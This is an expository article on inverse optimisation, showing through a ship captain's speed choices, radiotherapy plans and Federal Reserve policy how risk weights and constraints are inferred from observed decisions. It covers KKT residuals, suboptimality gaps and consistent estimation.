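# Inferring an Agent's Risk Weights from Its Observed Choices by Inverse Constrained Optimisation

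## What is inferred, and from what

Inverse optimisation is a family of mathematical methods that use an agent's choices to infer the goals or limits that would explain them. Ordinary optimisation takes a goal and a set of limits as given and computes the best choice. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a machine. Often it has to trade speed, cost or reward against several risks at once, and the unknown part of its goal is then a short list of risk weights, one per risk. Each weight measures how much of other goods the agent gives up to reduce that risk.

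People who make such trade-offs every day can rarely state the weights they use. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving, where a driver balances several aims at once and it is hard to write down exactly how to trade them off. Choosing a ship's speed raises the same difficulty. Pant, Fernandez and Sahoo (2026), in *Inverse Control Constrained Optimization of Vessel Speed Decisions Under Environmental Risk*, used more than 14 million position reports from ships in the United States Arctic to estimate the weights on ice and on whales implicit in the ships' speeds. A much simpler example of a captain choosing a speed is enough to explain the ideas.

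### One captain, one hazard

The captain has to pick a speed v. In open water she would sail at 12 knots. Elsewhere there is a local hazard, which the number r measures: zero for open water, higher for thicker ice. Suppose she picks the speed that makes this cost as small as possible:

cost(v) = ½(v − 12)² + w·r·v

An objective is a quantity that an agent tries to minimise or maximise. The first part of the captain's objective grows as the speed moves away from 12 knots. The second part grows with both speed and hazard, and its coefficient w is the captain's risk weight.

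Finding the best speed takes one step of school calculus. As the speed rises, the first part of the cost changes at the rate v − 12 and the second at the rate w·r. At the cheapest speed the two rates cancel, so v − 12 + w·r = 0, which gives

v = 12 − w·r

With w = 1.5 and r = 2, the best speed is 9 knots, at a cost of 31.5, compared with 32 at either 8 or 10 knots. Calculating the choice from a given weight in this way is the forward problem.

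The inverse problem turns the formula round. An observer who does not know w sees the captain doing 9 knots where r = 2, and solves for the weight:

w = (12 − v)/r = (12 − 9)/2 = 1.5

The result is an exchange rate between exposure to the hazard and lateness. At 9 knots, slowing slightly more raises the captain's lateness penalty by 3 units per knot and lowers her exposure, r·v, by 2 units per knot. If she slows to exactly 9 knots, she is treating 2 units of exposure as equivalent to 3 units of penalty, or 1.5 per unit of exposure.

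The observer inferred the weight of 1.5 from the captain's speed of 9 knots, the preferred speed of 12 knots, the hazard reading of 2 and the shape of the cost function. An error in any of the last three would change the inferred weight. If the captain's preferred speed is really 11 knots, the same 9 knots implies a weight of 1. If another chart grades the same ice as 4, the weight is 0.75, although nothing about the captain has changed. A risk weight has units, and the number means little without them. It also depends on how the rest of the objective is scaled. Multiplying the whole cost by ten leaves the best speed unchanged, so the figure of 1.5 depends on the convention that the first term has a coefficient of one half.

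Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) state the same two problems in general form in their survey, *Inverse Optimization*. The forward problem is to choose x from a set of permitted choices to minimise f(x, θ), where θ is whatever the observer does not know. The inverse problem is to find values of θ for which the observed x is a best choice. For the captain, x is the speed and θ is the weight. In other problems, θ may describe the limits on the choice instead of the objective, or both. A data set normally holds many choices that the agent made under different conditions but with the same θ. In real records, a single θ can seldom make every choice exactly best, so most methods for such data accept a θ that makes the choices nearly best by some chosen measure.

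Chan and colleagues also distinguish two uses of the inverse calculation, design and estimation. In design, for example, a port authority that knows what delay costs a captain, and wants her to sail at 9 knots, can compute the charge that would make 9 knots her cheapest speed. For a captain with no concern for hazard, the charge is 3 units per knot. In estimation, the choices have already been made, and the observer wants to learn the reasons for them. Inferring risk weights is an estimation problem, which is harder because the authority can set any charge that works, while the observer has to find the weight that actually determined the speed.

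### Penalties and hard limits

So far the captain could have picked any speed she liked. Most agents also face constraints, which are limits on the permitted choices. Suppose a stretch of open water has a speed limit of 10 knots. The captain would prefer 12 but sails at 10, so the limit is a binding constraint. If the limit were 15 knots, she would sail at 12. The constraint would then be slack, because removing it would not change her speed.

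The multiplier of a binding constraint, which economists call its shadow price, is the rate at which the agent's lowest attainable cost falls as the limit is loosened. At 10 knots in open water the captain's cost is ½ × 2² = 2. At 10.1 knots it is 1.805, a drop of 0.195, or 1.95 per knot. For a very small loosening the rate is 2, which is the multiplier. A slack constraint has a multiplier of zero.

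Both the multiplier on a hard limit and the coefficient on a penalised risk can be called a "weight", and it can be impossible to tell them apart from a single observation. Suppose a second captain is indifferent to hazard but is under orders to keep her exposure, r·v, at or below 18. Where r = 2, the order limits her to 9 knots, and she sails at that speed. One more unit of permitted exposure would let her go half a knot faster, and at 9 knots extra speed is worth 3 units per knot to her. The multiplier on the order is therefore 1.5, which equals the first captain's risk weight, and the two captains sail at the same speed.

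They part company as soon as the ice changes.

| Hazard r | Speed of the captain with risk weight 1.5 | Speed of the captain under the exposure cap | Multiplier on the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 knots | 12 knots | 0 |
| 2 | 9 knots | 9 knots | 1.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 knots | 6 knots | 2 |

The first captain's weight stays at 1.5 throughout because it is part of her objective, while the second captain's multiplier changes with how tightly the cap constrains her in each ice condition. In light ice the second captain does not slow down at all, and in heavy ice she slows down more than the first. An analyst who took 1.5 from the middle row and treated it as a fixed risk weight would predict 7.5 knots for both ships at r = 3, which is a knot and a half too high for the second. The advice to a regulator also differs, because loosening the cap changes only the second captain's speed.

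Published studies do not always distinguish constraints from penalties. Pant and colleagues model ice and whales as penalised risks in the objective, and the only hard limit is the range of speeds open to the ship. But they describe some groups of ships as "strongly shaped by ice-related constraints". In the terms used here, those ships have a large estimated coefficient on ice.

### What "as if" claims

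Pant and colleagues call the trade-offs they recover implicit, meaning only that the agent behaves as if it were minimising a cost function that contains the weight. The captain need not know about w. Suppose she makes no trade-off at all and just follows a rule of thumb, slowing by 1.5 knots for every grade of hazard. Her speeds will still match 12 − 1.5r exactly, and a weight of 1.5 will predict all of them.

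The claim still constrains how the speed varies with the hazard. A single crossing cannot contradict the model, since any speed below 12 knots corresponds to some positive weight, but two crossings can. For example, the model poorly describes a captain who does 9 knots out of habit in every kind of ice. Her speed implies w = 1.5 where r = 2 and w = 1 where r = 3, and no single weight gives 9 knots in both cases.

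Philosophers of economics disagree about how much more the number could mean. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) defend mentalism, which treats preferences and beliefs as real things that nobody observes directly, much like electrons, against behaviourism, which treats them as only ways of redescribing what people do. On the mentalist view, the weight is a guess about something in the captain's mind, so an interview or an entry in her log can count as evidence against 1.5. On the behaviourist view, the weight is shorthand for a pattern of speeds, so only other speeds can count as evidence against it.

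The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry distinguishes agents that have preferences as states of mind from those that don't. Humans, and perhaps the higher animals, have them, so their choices can be evidence about those states. Machines, plants and institutions don't. Their behaviour may still look like orderly choice, but preferences reconstructed from it are not claims about anything mental. Ship speeds probably fall somewhere in between. An owner's schedule, a charter contract and a captain's judgement may all contribute to the same speed of 9 knots. If so, the weight of 1.5 describes the arrangement as a whole rather than any one person.

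An agent also may not endorse the weight inferred from her choices. People choose out of habit, tradition and moral commitment as well as concern for their own good, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the economist Amartya Sen. If a captain's company orders 9 knots in moderate ice, her speed leads to an inferred weight of 1.5 per unit of exposure whether she thinks the order is timid or reckless. Showing that she thinks 1.5 is the right weight would take evidence that the speed record does not contain.

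### Where the idea comes from

Economists were the first to ask how far choices could stand in for motives. In 1938 Samuelson argued that utility, the satisfaction a person was supposed to get from goods, had lost its standing as a psychological concept, and that using it to explain behaviour had become circular. He proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference through choice alone. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they kept the technique under the name revealed preference.

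A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was cheaper reveals that she prefers the first, because she could have bought the second and had money left over. Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and she spends 4 on two pears when two apples would have cost 2. The next week the prices swap, and she spends 4 on two apples when two pears would have cost 2. The two purchases reveal contradictory preferences, and no account that assumes she always wants more fruit can explain both.

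Such contradictions may run through a longer chain of purchases, each basket revealed preferred to the next, until the last turns out to be strictly preferred to the first. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, began the work that led to the central theorem on the subject, which appeared in 1967. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it, purchases free of such cycles always fit some continuous, increasing utility function, and purchases that contain one never do. The test reduces to a search for two numbers per purchase, a utility level u and a positive number λ, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

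uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ)

where pᵗ is the list of prices at purchase t and xᵗ the basket bought. The number λ acts as a shadow price on the shopper's budget.

The theorem depends on the requirement that utility be increasing. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without some such restriction every data set passes, because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets may buy anything. Afriat's approach assumes very little about the form of the objective and mainly tests whether any suitable objective exists. Risk-weight estimation assumes a specific formula, which lets it estimate numerical values for the weights.

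Engineers approached the inverse problem differently, starting from a control law, which is a fixed rule that sets a system's controls from its current state. The captain's v = 12 − 1.5r is a simple example. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) took the law as given and asked for all the performance indices, or objectives, under which it is optimal, allowing for more than one. He answered the question for linear systems with a single control variable and a quadratic cost.

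The version operations researchers took up began with maps and networks. Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, considered how to recover the weight of each link in a network from information about which routes are shortest. One source of the problem was seismic tomography, which uses earthquake waves to study the Earth's interior. This is a clear case of as-if optimisation, because a seismic wave takes the quickest path through rock without choosing it.

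Machine learning researchers extended the question to agents that act step by step, where each action affects later situations. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sought the reward function that an agent is maximising, given its observed behaviour. The main obstacle was that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, which they called degeneracy. As a rule of thumb, they preferred the reward under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Abbeel and Ng later wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features, the sequential counterpart of a list of risk weights.

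A year after Ng and Russell, Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, solved the inverse problem for linear programmes, in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. They started from a prior guess at the costs and a choice that may not be optimal under that guess, and looked for the smallest change to the costs that would make the choice optimal. If the measure of change is the sum of the individual adjustments, or the largest of them, the inverse problem is itself a linear programme, so the same software can solve both.

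## Computing weights from single decisions

The formula w = (12 − v)/r works because the captain is free to go a little faster or a little slower. It does not apply when a speed limit stops the captain from going faster, or when the captain weighs several risks, since one equation cannot determine several weights. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test of whether a choice is optimal under constraints, handle both cases.

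### The optimality conditions with the choice filled in

Suppose an agent minimises f(x) while keeping the functions g₁(x), g₂(x) and so on at or below zero. For example, a speed limit of 10 knots can be written as g(v) = v − 10 ≤ 0. Each constraint has a multiplier λᵢ, also called its shadow price, and ∇ denotes the rate of change as x varies. A choice x passes the test if some set of multipliers satisfies all four conditions.

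| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | ∇f(x) + Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x) = 0 | Only the constraints stop the agent from doing better |
| Feasibility | gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 | The choice respects every limit |
| Non-negative multipliers | λᵢ ≥ 0 | Loosening a limit never hurts |
| Complementary slackness | λᵢ·gᵢ(x) = 0 | A slack constraint has a multiplier of zero |

The test is exact for convex problems, provided some choice satisfies every limit with room to spare. In a convex problem, the cost curves upwards or runs straight, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and any weighted average of two permitted choices is also permitted.

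Once the observer substitutes the observed x, the rates of change of the constraints and the values gᵢ(x) become known numbers. The weights and the multipliers are then the only unknowns in the equations and inequalities, which are all linear if the objective is a weighted sum.

For the captain under a 10-knot limit the conditions are

(v − 12) + w·r + λ = 0,  v ≤ 10,  λ ≥ 0,  λ·(v − 10) = 0

If she travels at 9 knots where r = 2, the limit is slack and λ is zero. Stationarity becomes −3 + 2w = 0, which gives w = 1.5, as before. If she travels at 10 knots where r = 1, the limit may be what stops her going faster, so λ can be any non-negative number. Stationarity then gives w = 2 − λ, so the observer learns only that w is at most 2. An interior choice therefore gives an equation for the weight, but a boundary choice gives only an inequality, which is one reason choices may not determine a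 weight uniquely.

A second risk adds a second unknown weight. Let s measure the density of whales, and let the captain's cost be ½(v − 12)² + (a·r + b·s)·v. A speed of 8.5 knots where r = 2 and s = 1 gives 2a + b = 3.5. A speed of 9 knots where r = 1 and s = 3 gives a + 3b = 3. The only solution is a = 1.5 and b = 0.5.

When the unknowns are in the constraints, the multipliers, which are also unknown, multiply them. Chan and colleagues point out that the inverse problem is then no longer easy to solve in general.

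### Why the inverse of a linear programme is another linear programme

In a linear programme, the rates of change do not depend on x, so the observed choice matters only because it shows which constraints bind. Ahuja and Orlin's *Inverse Optimization, Part I* (1998) bases its method on this fact.

Write the forward problem as minimising Σ dⱼxⱼ subject to constraints of the form Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ bᵢ. An observed choice is optimal under the costs d if and only if there are non-negative multipliers πᵢ such that, for every j,

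dⱼ = Σ aᵢⱼπᵢ, with the sum running over the binding constraints only

Slack constraints drop out because their multipliers are zero. Both the equations and the sign conditions are linear in d and π.

Suppose a shipping manager has to move at least 10 thousand tonnes of cargo. She can send it by an icy route, which takes at most 6 thousand tonnes, or through whale grounds. She sends 6 by the ice and 4 past the whales. Both constraints bind. If p is the multiplier on the cargo requirement and q the multiplier on the capacity of the icy route, her costs per thousand tonnes must satisfy

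d(ice) = p − q,  d(whales) = p,  p ≥ 0,  q ≥ 0

She therefore treats the icy route as no more costly than the other. Many pairs of costs meet that condition, so the observer chooses a pair as close as possible to the prior guess. Suppose the guess is 5 for ice and 3 for whales. The smallest total adjustment is 2, which the observer can achieve by giving both routes the same cost, anywhere from 3 to 5. If the observer minimises the larger of the two adjustments instead, both costs become 4. Either version is a linear programme, because we can replace each absolute value |dⱼ − cⱼ| with a new variable that is at least dⱼ − cⱼ and at least cⱼ − dⱼ.

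Ahuja and Orlin also found a way to get the answer from the original problem. Their method keeps the guessed costs, drops the slack constraints, and looks for the lowest-cost choice in which no quantity moves more than one unit from its observed value. For the manager, that choice is to send 5 each way, which costs 40 instead of 42. The saving of 2 equals the smallest total adjustment.

One use they list is a decision with several objectives. An analyst has provisional weights on the objectives and wants the smallest change to them that would make a proposed choice optimal. Estimating risk weights from a prior guess takes this same form.

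The method fails if the data are slightly off. If the recorded amounts are 5.9 and 4.2 thousand tonnes, no constraint binds, so every multiplier is zero and the only costs that fit are zero for both routes. Chan, Lee and Terekhov, in a paper on closed-form solutions, show that this happens for any observed point strictly inside the permitted region, however close it is to the edge. They repair the method by moving the point to the nearest constraint and using that constraint's coefficients as the costs. For the manager, this is the cargo requirement, so the two routes get equal costs.

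The repaired estimate can be unstable. If the records had been 5.95 and 4.15, the capacity limit would have been nearer, and the estimated costs would have been −1 for ice and 0 for whales. Changing each record by 50 tonnes therefore changes the estimate from a manager who is indifferent between the routes to one who seeks out ice.

### Three ways to measure a near miss

To fit weights to many noisy choices, the analyst picks the weights that minimise the total loss, where the loss measures how badly the weights fit each choice. Three losses are common, and they can give different weights from the same data.

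Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, measure how far the observed choice is from satisfying the KKT conditions. They substitute the choice into the stationarity and complementary slackness conditions, call the amounts by which it violates them residuals, and choose the weights and multipliers together to make the residuals small.

The suboptimality gap is the extra cost of the observed choice compared with the best available one, under the candidate weights. In *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015) proposed it as a loss for repeated decisions made under changing conditions. One advantage is that it can be read directly as the amount the agent appears to have given up.

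In *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) compare observed and predicted choices directly. Their loss is the squared distance between the observed choice and the nearest choice that the candidate weights predict.

A small example shows how the three differ. A captain with a true weight of 1.5 sails under a 10-knot limit. Where r = 1, she would prefer to sail at 10.5 knots, so she sails at 10, but a faulty log records her speed as 9 knots. Where r = 2, she sails at 9 knots, and the log records this correctly.

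At the true weight, the second crossing has no error on any measure. For the first crossing:

- Stationarity leaves a residual of 9 − 12 + 1.5 + λ, or λ − 1.5, and slackness leaves −λ. The multiplier that makes the sum of squares smallest is 0.75, and the sum is then 1.125.
- Under her cost function 9 knots costs 18 and 10 knots costs 17, so the suboptimality gap is 1.
- The predicted speed is 10 knots and the recorded speed 9, so the squared distance is 1.

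The table gives the totals over both crossings for this weight and two higher ones.

| Candidate weight | KKT residual | Suboptimality gap | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 1.125 | 1.000 | **1.000** |
| 1.67 | **1.000** | 0.889 | 1.111 |
| 1.75 | 1.031 | **0.875** | 1.250 |

Each loss is smallest at the weight in bold. Only minimising the distance recovers 1.5. Any weight up to 2 predicts 10 knots in light ice, so changing the weight within that range brings the prediction no closer to the faulty reading, and the heavy-ice crossing determines which weight minimises the distance. A higher weight does reduce the gap and the residual in light ice, because it makes slow sailing look less wasteful, even though it worsens the fit in heavy ice.

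The three measures disagree only because of the limit. Without it, the squared residual would equal the squared distance and the gap would be half the squared distance, so all three would give the same weight.

All of these methods need a normalisation. If every coefficient in the objective is free, setting them all to zero makes both the residual and the gap zero, because every choice is then optimal. Keshavarz and colleagues suggest fixing the coefficient on a part of the objective that the analyst already knows. The ½ on the captain's lateness is a fixed coefficient of this kind. The analyst can instead require the weights to sum to one.

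### Cheap losses and consistent ones

Minimising the KKT residual or the suboptimality gap takes little computation. When the unknown weights enter the objective linearly and the constraints are known, both lead to convex problems, which standard software solves reliably even with many weights. In one test, Keshavarz and colleagues simulated 200 purchasing decisions over five products by a consumer with a known utility function. They then fitted a simpler, quadratic function to the purchases, and its relative error was 5.4% on those data and 6% on new data.

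Minimising the distance is much harder. The analyst must solve the forward problem again for every observation with each candidate set of weights, and the total loss can have several local minima. Aswani and colleagues proved the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. When there are only a few risks, they propose laying a fine grid over the possible weights and trying every point, which they consider practical for up to four or five unknowns. For larger problems, they first smooth the noisy choices by averaging those made in similar conditions, then fit the weights to the smoothed values.

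The extra work yields a consistent estimator, meaning one that converges to the true value as the data grow without limit. Aswani and colleagues proved this for the distance loss under certain conditions. The most important are that the forward problem is correct, that different weights lead to different choices, and that the noise averages zero and is unrelated to the conditions of the decision. The last condition fails if, for example, a captain always sails a knot slower than the model predicts, for reasons the model omits.

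Their counterexample for the methods that need less computation is simple enough to check by hand. An agent picks x between 0 and 10 to minimise x² − (θ + u)·x. The best choice is (θ + u)/2, capped at 10. The true θ is 10, and u is 0 or 20 with equal probability, so the agent chooses 5 or 10. Measurement noise adds or subtracts 1, so the observer sees 4, 6, 9 and 11 equally often.

With unlimited data, the distance loss gives the right answer, 10, while the KKT residual gives about 6.59 and a related loss, due to Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis, gives about 9.84. This third loss measures how much the agent could still reduce its cost by moving within the permitted range if the cost kept changing at its current rate. More data makes the two wrong answers more precise but doesn't move them towards 10.

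The proof does not cover the suboptimality gap, and in this example the estimate from the gap depends on how the analyst handles the reading of 11. That reading lies outside the permitted range and has a lower cost than any permitted choice, so its gap is negative. If the analyst keeps the negative value, the estimate converges to 10. If the analyst takes absolute values, as Chan and colleagues do in their general definition, it converges to 8. If the analyst trims 11 back to 10 before fitting, it converges to 9, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning can bias the weight.

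Aswani and colleagues also found in simulations that the KKT method's accuracy depended on how often optimal choices lay at a limit. When the forward problem was a linear programme, where nearly every optimal choice lies on a boundary, the method's average error was 0.87 with 10 observations and still 0.82 with 1,000. When it was a quadratic problem with more interior choices, the KKT error fell from 0.51 to 0.02, and the distance method's error fell from 0.46 to below 0.01. An analyst whose agents seldom reach a limit may therefore lose little accuracy by using the KKT method, which takes less computation.

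Consistency also does not guarantee better predictions in small samples. In a simulation where the fitted model was wrong, the KKT method predicted slightly better than the distance method with 10, 30 or 50 observations, but the distance method predicted clearly better with 300.

The same authors tried the methods on a thermostat in a building on the University of California's Berkeley campus. In their model, occupants trade comfort against energy use when they choose a setting between 70 and 76 degrees Fahrenheit as the outside temperature changes. They fitted the model to up to 1,000 settings and predicted 14,500 others. With 1,000 settings, the mean squared error was 1.31 for the distance loss and about 2.2 for each of the two alternatives. Nobody knows the occupants' true weight on energy, so the comparison shows that the distance loss predicted better, but not that its estimated weight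 is right.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues defend the gap as a workable stand-in for the distance. If the observed choice is within the limits and the objective has a minimum curvature γ, then

suboptimality gap ≥ ½·γ·(distance)²

so a small gap guarantees a prediction close to the observed choice. The captain's γ is 1. In the table, the total gap of 0.875 at w = 1.75 guarantees a total squared distance of at most 1.75, and the actual figure is 1.25. For a linear objective γ is zero and the guarantee disappears. A choice can then be almost as cheap as the best one and yet be far from it.

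### What the gap matches

The suboptimality gap is convex in the weights whenever the objective is linear in them, and the reason takes only a few lines. For a single observed choice x̂,

gap(w) = f(x̂, w) − minimum over x of f(x, w)

With x̂ fixed, the first term is linear in w. The second term, the lowest attainable cost, is concave in w, meaning that the lowest cost under the average of two sets of weights is at least the average of their two lowest costs. This is because any choice's cost under the averaged weights is the average of its costs under the two sets, and neither of those can be below the lowest cost for that set. Subtracting a concave function from a linear one leaves a convex function, and a sum of convex functions over many observations is still convex.

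The argument doesn't depend on the shape of f in x, so it holds even if the captain can choose only from a short list of speeds. But the set of permitted choices must not depend on the weights.

Convexity also makes it possible to say exactly what a fitted weight reproduces. Suppose there are two risks, A(x) and B(x), with weights α and 1 − α that sum to one, and a known remaining cost c(x):

f(x, α) = c(x) + α·A(x) + (1 − α)·B(x)

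Let xᵢ be the observed choices and xᵢ* the choices predicted at α. As α rises slightly, the cost of each observed choice changes at the rate A(xᵢ) − B(xᵢ). The lowest attainable cost changes at the rate A(xᵢ*) − B(xᵢ*). The predicted choice shifts as well, but near a minimum a small shift has almost no effect on cost, so it drops out of the calculation. The total gap therefore changes at the rate

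Σ [A(xᵢ) − B(xᵢ)] − Σ [A(xᵢ*) − B(xᵢ*)]

If the total gap is smallest at an α strictly between 0 and 1, and the predicted choices are unique, this rate is zero at that α. The total difference between the two risks is then the same at the observed and predicted choices. The maximum-entropy models used for sequences of actions have a similar matching property.

The match holds for the difference between the two total exposures, not for each total. Suppose a captain does 8.5 knots on two crossings, one with ice 4 and whales 1, the other with ice 1 and whales 3. Her exposure to each risk is its level times her speed, and she has the usual preference for 12 knots. Her ice exposure totals 42.5 and her whale exposure 34, a difference of 8.5. The predicted speeds are 11 − 3α and 9 + 2α. The squared gap between predicted and observed speeds, summed over both crossings, is smallest at α = 0.5, where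 the predicted speeds are 9.5 and 10 knots. Predicted ice exposure is then 48 and whale exposure 39.5. Both totals are higher than the observed ones, but the difference is still 8.5.

The fitted weight reproduces the difference exactly, but it misses the two speeds by 1 and 1.5 knots and overstates each exposure by 5.5 units. An analyst who checks only the difference would not notice these errors. Because the weights must sum to one, the model cannot represent a captain who is this cautious about both risks.

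The derivation also explains why the gap gives a good result in the counterexample. The estimate depends on the observed choices only through a total, and the readings 4, 6, 9 and 11 have the same total as the true choices 5, 5, 10 and 10, so the errors cancel. They would no longer cancel if we took absolute values or trimmed the 11.

### Weights behind radiotherapy plans

Radiotherapy planning can be treated as an inverse problem with several risks. Radiation that reaches a tumour also reaches healthy organs, and sparing one organ can mean a higher dose to another. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi (2022), in *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions*, describe how clinicians make this trade-off. A planner starts with a scan that outlines the tumour and the organs at risk, and looks for beam directions, shapes and intensities that meet the clinical guidelines. An oncologist accepts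 the plan or returns it with instructions, and this may happen several times. Guidelines differ between institutions, and most accepted plans do not meet all of them at once, so the decision depends partly on the oncologist's unwritten priorities.

Chan, Craig, Lee and Sharpe applied inverse optimisation to this setting in *Generalized Inverse Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Cancer Therapy* (2014). The forward problem is a linear programme with several objectives, and the inverse problem is to find their weights. An approved plan is rarely a perfect optimum of such a model. According to Aswani and colleagues, the method can use a single observed solution that may be suboptimal or even break a constraint, because it relaxes strong duality, the condition that the objective value of an optimal choice equals a value computed from the multipliers. For a choice that satisfies the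 constraints, the smallest possible difference between these two values is the suboptimality gap.

As a made-up example, suppose the available plans score 2 and 6, 3 and 3, or 7 and 1 on damage to two organs, and the oncologist has approved a plan that scores 3 and 4. No weights make the approved plan optimal, because the plan with 3 and 3 does the same damage to the first organ and less to the second. With weight α on the first organ and 1 − α on the second, the approved plan has a weighted score of 4 − α. Its gap from the best available plan is smallest at α = 0.75, where it is 0.25. The approved plan is therefore closest to optimal if damage to the first organ counts three times as much as damage to the second.

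If the approved plan had scored 2 and 7, the estimate would have been α = 1, with zero weight on the second organ, because any positive weight there would favour the plan with 2 and 6. But the oncologist may still care about the second organ, and may have approved the plan for a reason not reflected in the two scores. Weights at the edge of their range therefore need separate treatment.

Later work has varied the design. According to Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi's review, Boutilier and colleagues fitted separate objectives for different groups of patients, and Ajayi and colleagues used inverse optimisation to select a small set of clinical objectives for prostate cancer. Leaving an objective out of such a model in effect sets its weight to zero.

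Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi argue that weights alone are not enough. An oncologist may reject a plan because it exceeds a limit, and no set of penalties represents a limit exactly. They therefore estimate the limits of the forward problem from both accepted and rejected breast cancer plans, since each rejected plan has a combination of doses that the limits must exclude.

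## Recovering weights from sequences of actions

So far, each decision has been independent of the others. The captain's speed on one crossing did not affect the ice, the schedule or her choices on the next. In practice, one action often affects later ones. An agent that waits today has to decide again tomorrow, whereas if it takes the risk today it may not have to face it again. Each action is then part of a plan, and an analyst who ignores the plan will misjudge the agent's risk weights.

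### When today's action changes tomorrow's options

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It specifies the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward or cost of each action in each state. Earlier history affects what happens next only through the current state. Many versions add a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The forward problem is now to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

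Suppose a ship reaches ice of grade 2, and the captain chooses to wait a day, which costs 1, rather than enter at once, which costs 2w. Each night there is an even chance that the ice clears, and she can then pass at no cost.

An analyst who considers only that day compares a cost of 1 with a cost of 2w and concludes that w is at least 0.5. But a day's wait buys only an even chance of clear water. If the captain's policy is to wait until the ice clears, the expected cost D of that policy satisfies

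D = 1 + ½·D

because half the time she wakes up where she started. So D is 2, and waiting is the better policy only if w is at least 1, twice the analyst's figure. Equations of this form, in which the cost of a state equals the immediate cost plus the expected cost of what follows, are known as Bellman equations. Every method for sequences has to solve one, or find a way round it.

### From a feedback rule to the cost weights

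When the state changes linearly and the costs are quadratic, an observer can recover the weights exactly. Suppose the captain starts a day x hours behind schedule and makes up u hours by sailing faster, so that she starts the next day x − u hours behind. Her cost for each day is x² + ρ·u², where ρ is her weight on the risk of hurrying. The observer sees her follow a feedback rule of making up half of any delay each day.

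Let m·x² be the total cost, from today onwards, of being x hours late under the best plan. The captain picks u to minimise ρu² + m(x − u)². At the minimum ρu = m(x − u), so u = k·x with k = m/(ρ + m). Putting this rule back into the total cost gives

m = 1 + ρk² + m(1 − k)²

which is the Riccati equation for this problem. The observer knows k and wants ρ. Since ρk = m(1 − k), the last two terms add up to m(1 − k), so m = 1/k and

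ρ = (1 − k)/k²

A captain who makes up half of every delay has k = ½ and therefore ρ = 2. If she cared only about the next day's lateness, the same rule would imply ρ = 1. A captain who looks further ahead gains more from hurrying, because an hour not made up today also adds to her lateness on later days. The same reluctance to hurry therefore implies a larger weight. Discounting later days lowers the implied weight, but by less than ignoring them does. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, ρ is 1.64. The analyst has to assume how far ahead the agent looks to infer a definite weight from the rule.

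With several state variables, m becomes a matrix and the simple formula no longer applies. The analyst instead tries candidate weights, solves the Riccati equation for each, and keeps the weights whose rule best fits the observed one. A rule often has more coefficients than there are unknown weights, so the analyst can also test whether any weights would justify it.

### The weights of the Federal Reserve

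Economists have applied this method to the US Federal Reserve, which adjusts a short-term interest rate in response to inflation and output. In *Revealed Preference of the Federal Reserve*, Salemi (1995) studied policy from 1947 to 1992. He estimated the relative weights the Fed placed on stabilising output, inflation, interest rates and money growth, and found evidence that policy was optimal within distinct regimes.

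Dennis (2004), in *The Policy Preferences of the U.S. Federal Reserve*, assumed that the Fed minimises the discounted sum of

(inflation − target)² + a·(output gap)² + b·(change in interest rate)²

The output gap is the percentage difference between actual output and the economy's estimated potential. The last term, interest-rate smoothing, penalises abrupt changes in the interest rate. The weight on inflation is fixed at one, so the other weights are measured relative to it. One equation relates output to past output and real interest rates, and another relates inflation to past inflation and output. Dennis estimated both equations, the weights and the target together by choosing the values that made the observed data most probable. He also added an error term to the interest-rate rule, reasoning that the Fed knows things an econometrician does not.

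His estimates follow, with standard errors in brackets where he gives them.

| | 1966–1979 | 1982–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on output, a | 3.14 (8.23) | 2.94 (5.69) |
| Weight on smoothing, b | 37.17 (57.85) | 4.52 (1.75) |
| Inflation target | 6.96% | 1.38% |

Only the later smoothing weight is clearly different from zero. Dennis interprets the output result as suggesting that the Fed did not aim to stabilise output, and watched the output gap only because it helps to predict inflation. He cites other studies that also put this weight near zero. His own estimate is too imprecise to support the conclusion, since the usual 95% interval extends to about 14. The data are compatible both with a Fed that ignored output and with one that cared about it several times as much as about inflation.

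An unrestricted rule for the interest rate has ten coefficients, while the optimal rule depends on only three unknowns, so he could use the seven extra restrictions to test whether the Fed's choices were optimal. He could reject the restrictions at the 5% significance level but not at the 1% level, which suggests that the Fed's choices were close to optimal for some set of weights, though the fit is marginal.

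Dennis also checked whether the apparent smoothing might come from persistent shocks to policy. When he allowed for such shocks, their estimated persistence was 0.016, with a standard error of 0.221, and the smoothing weight hardly changed. The discount factor, which is 0.99 per quarter in his main estimates, mattered much more. The smoothing weight is 1.69 with a discount factor of 0.95 and 6.56 with a factor of 1.00. The captain's weight on hurrying also falls as she discounts the future more.

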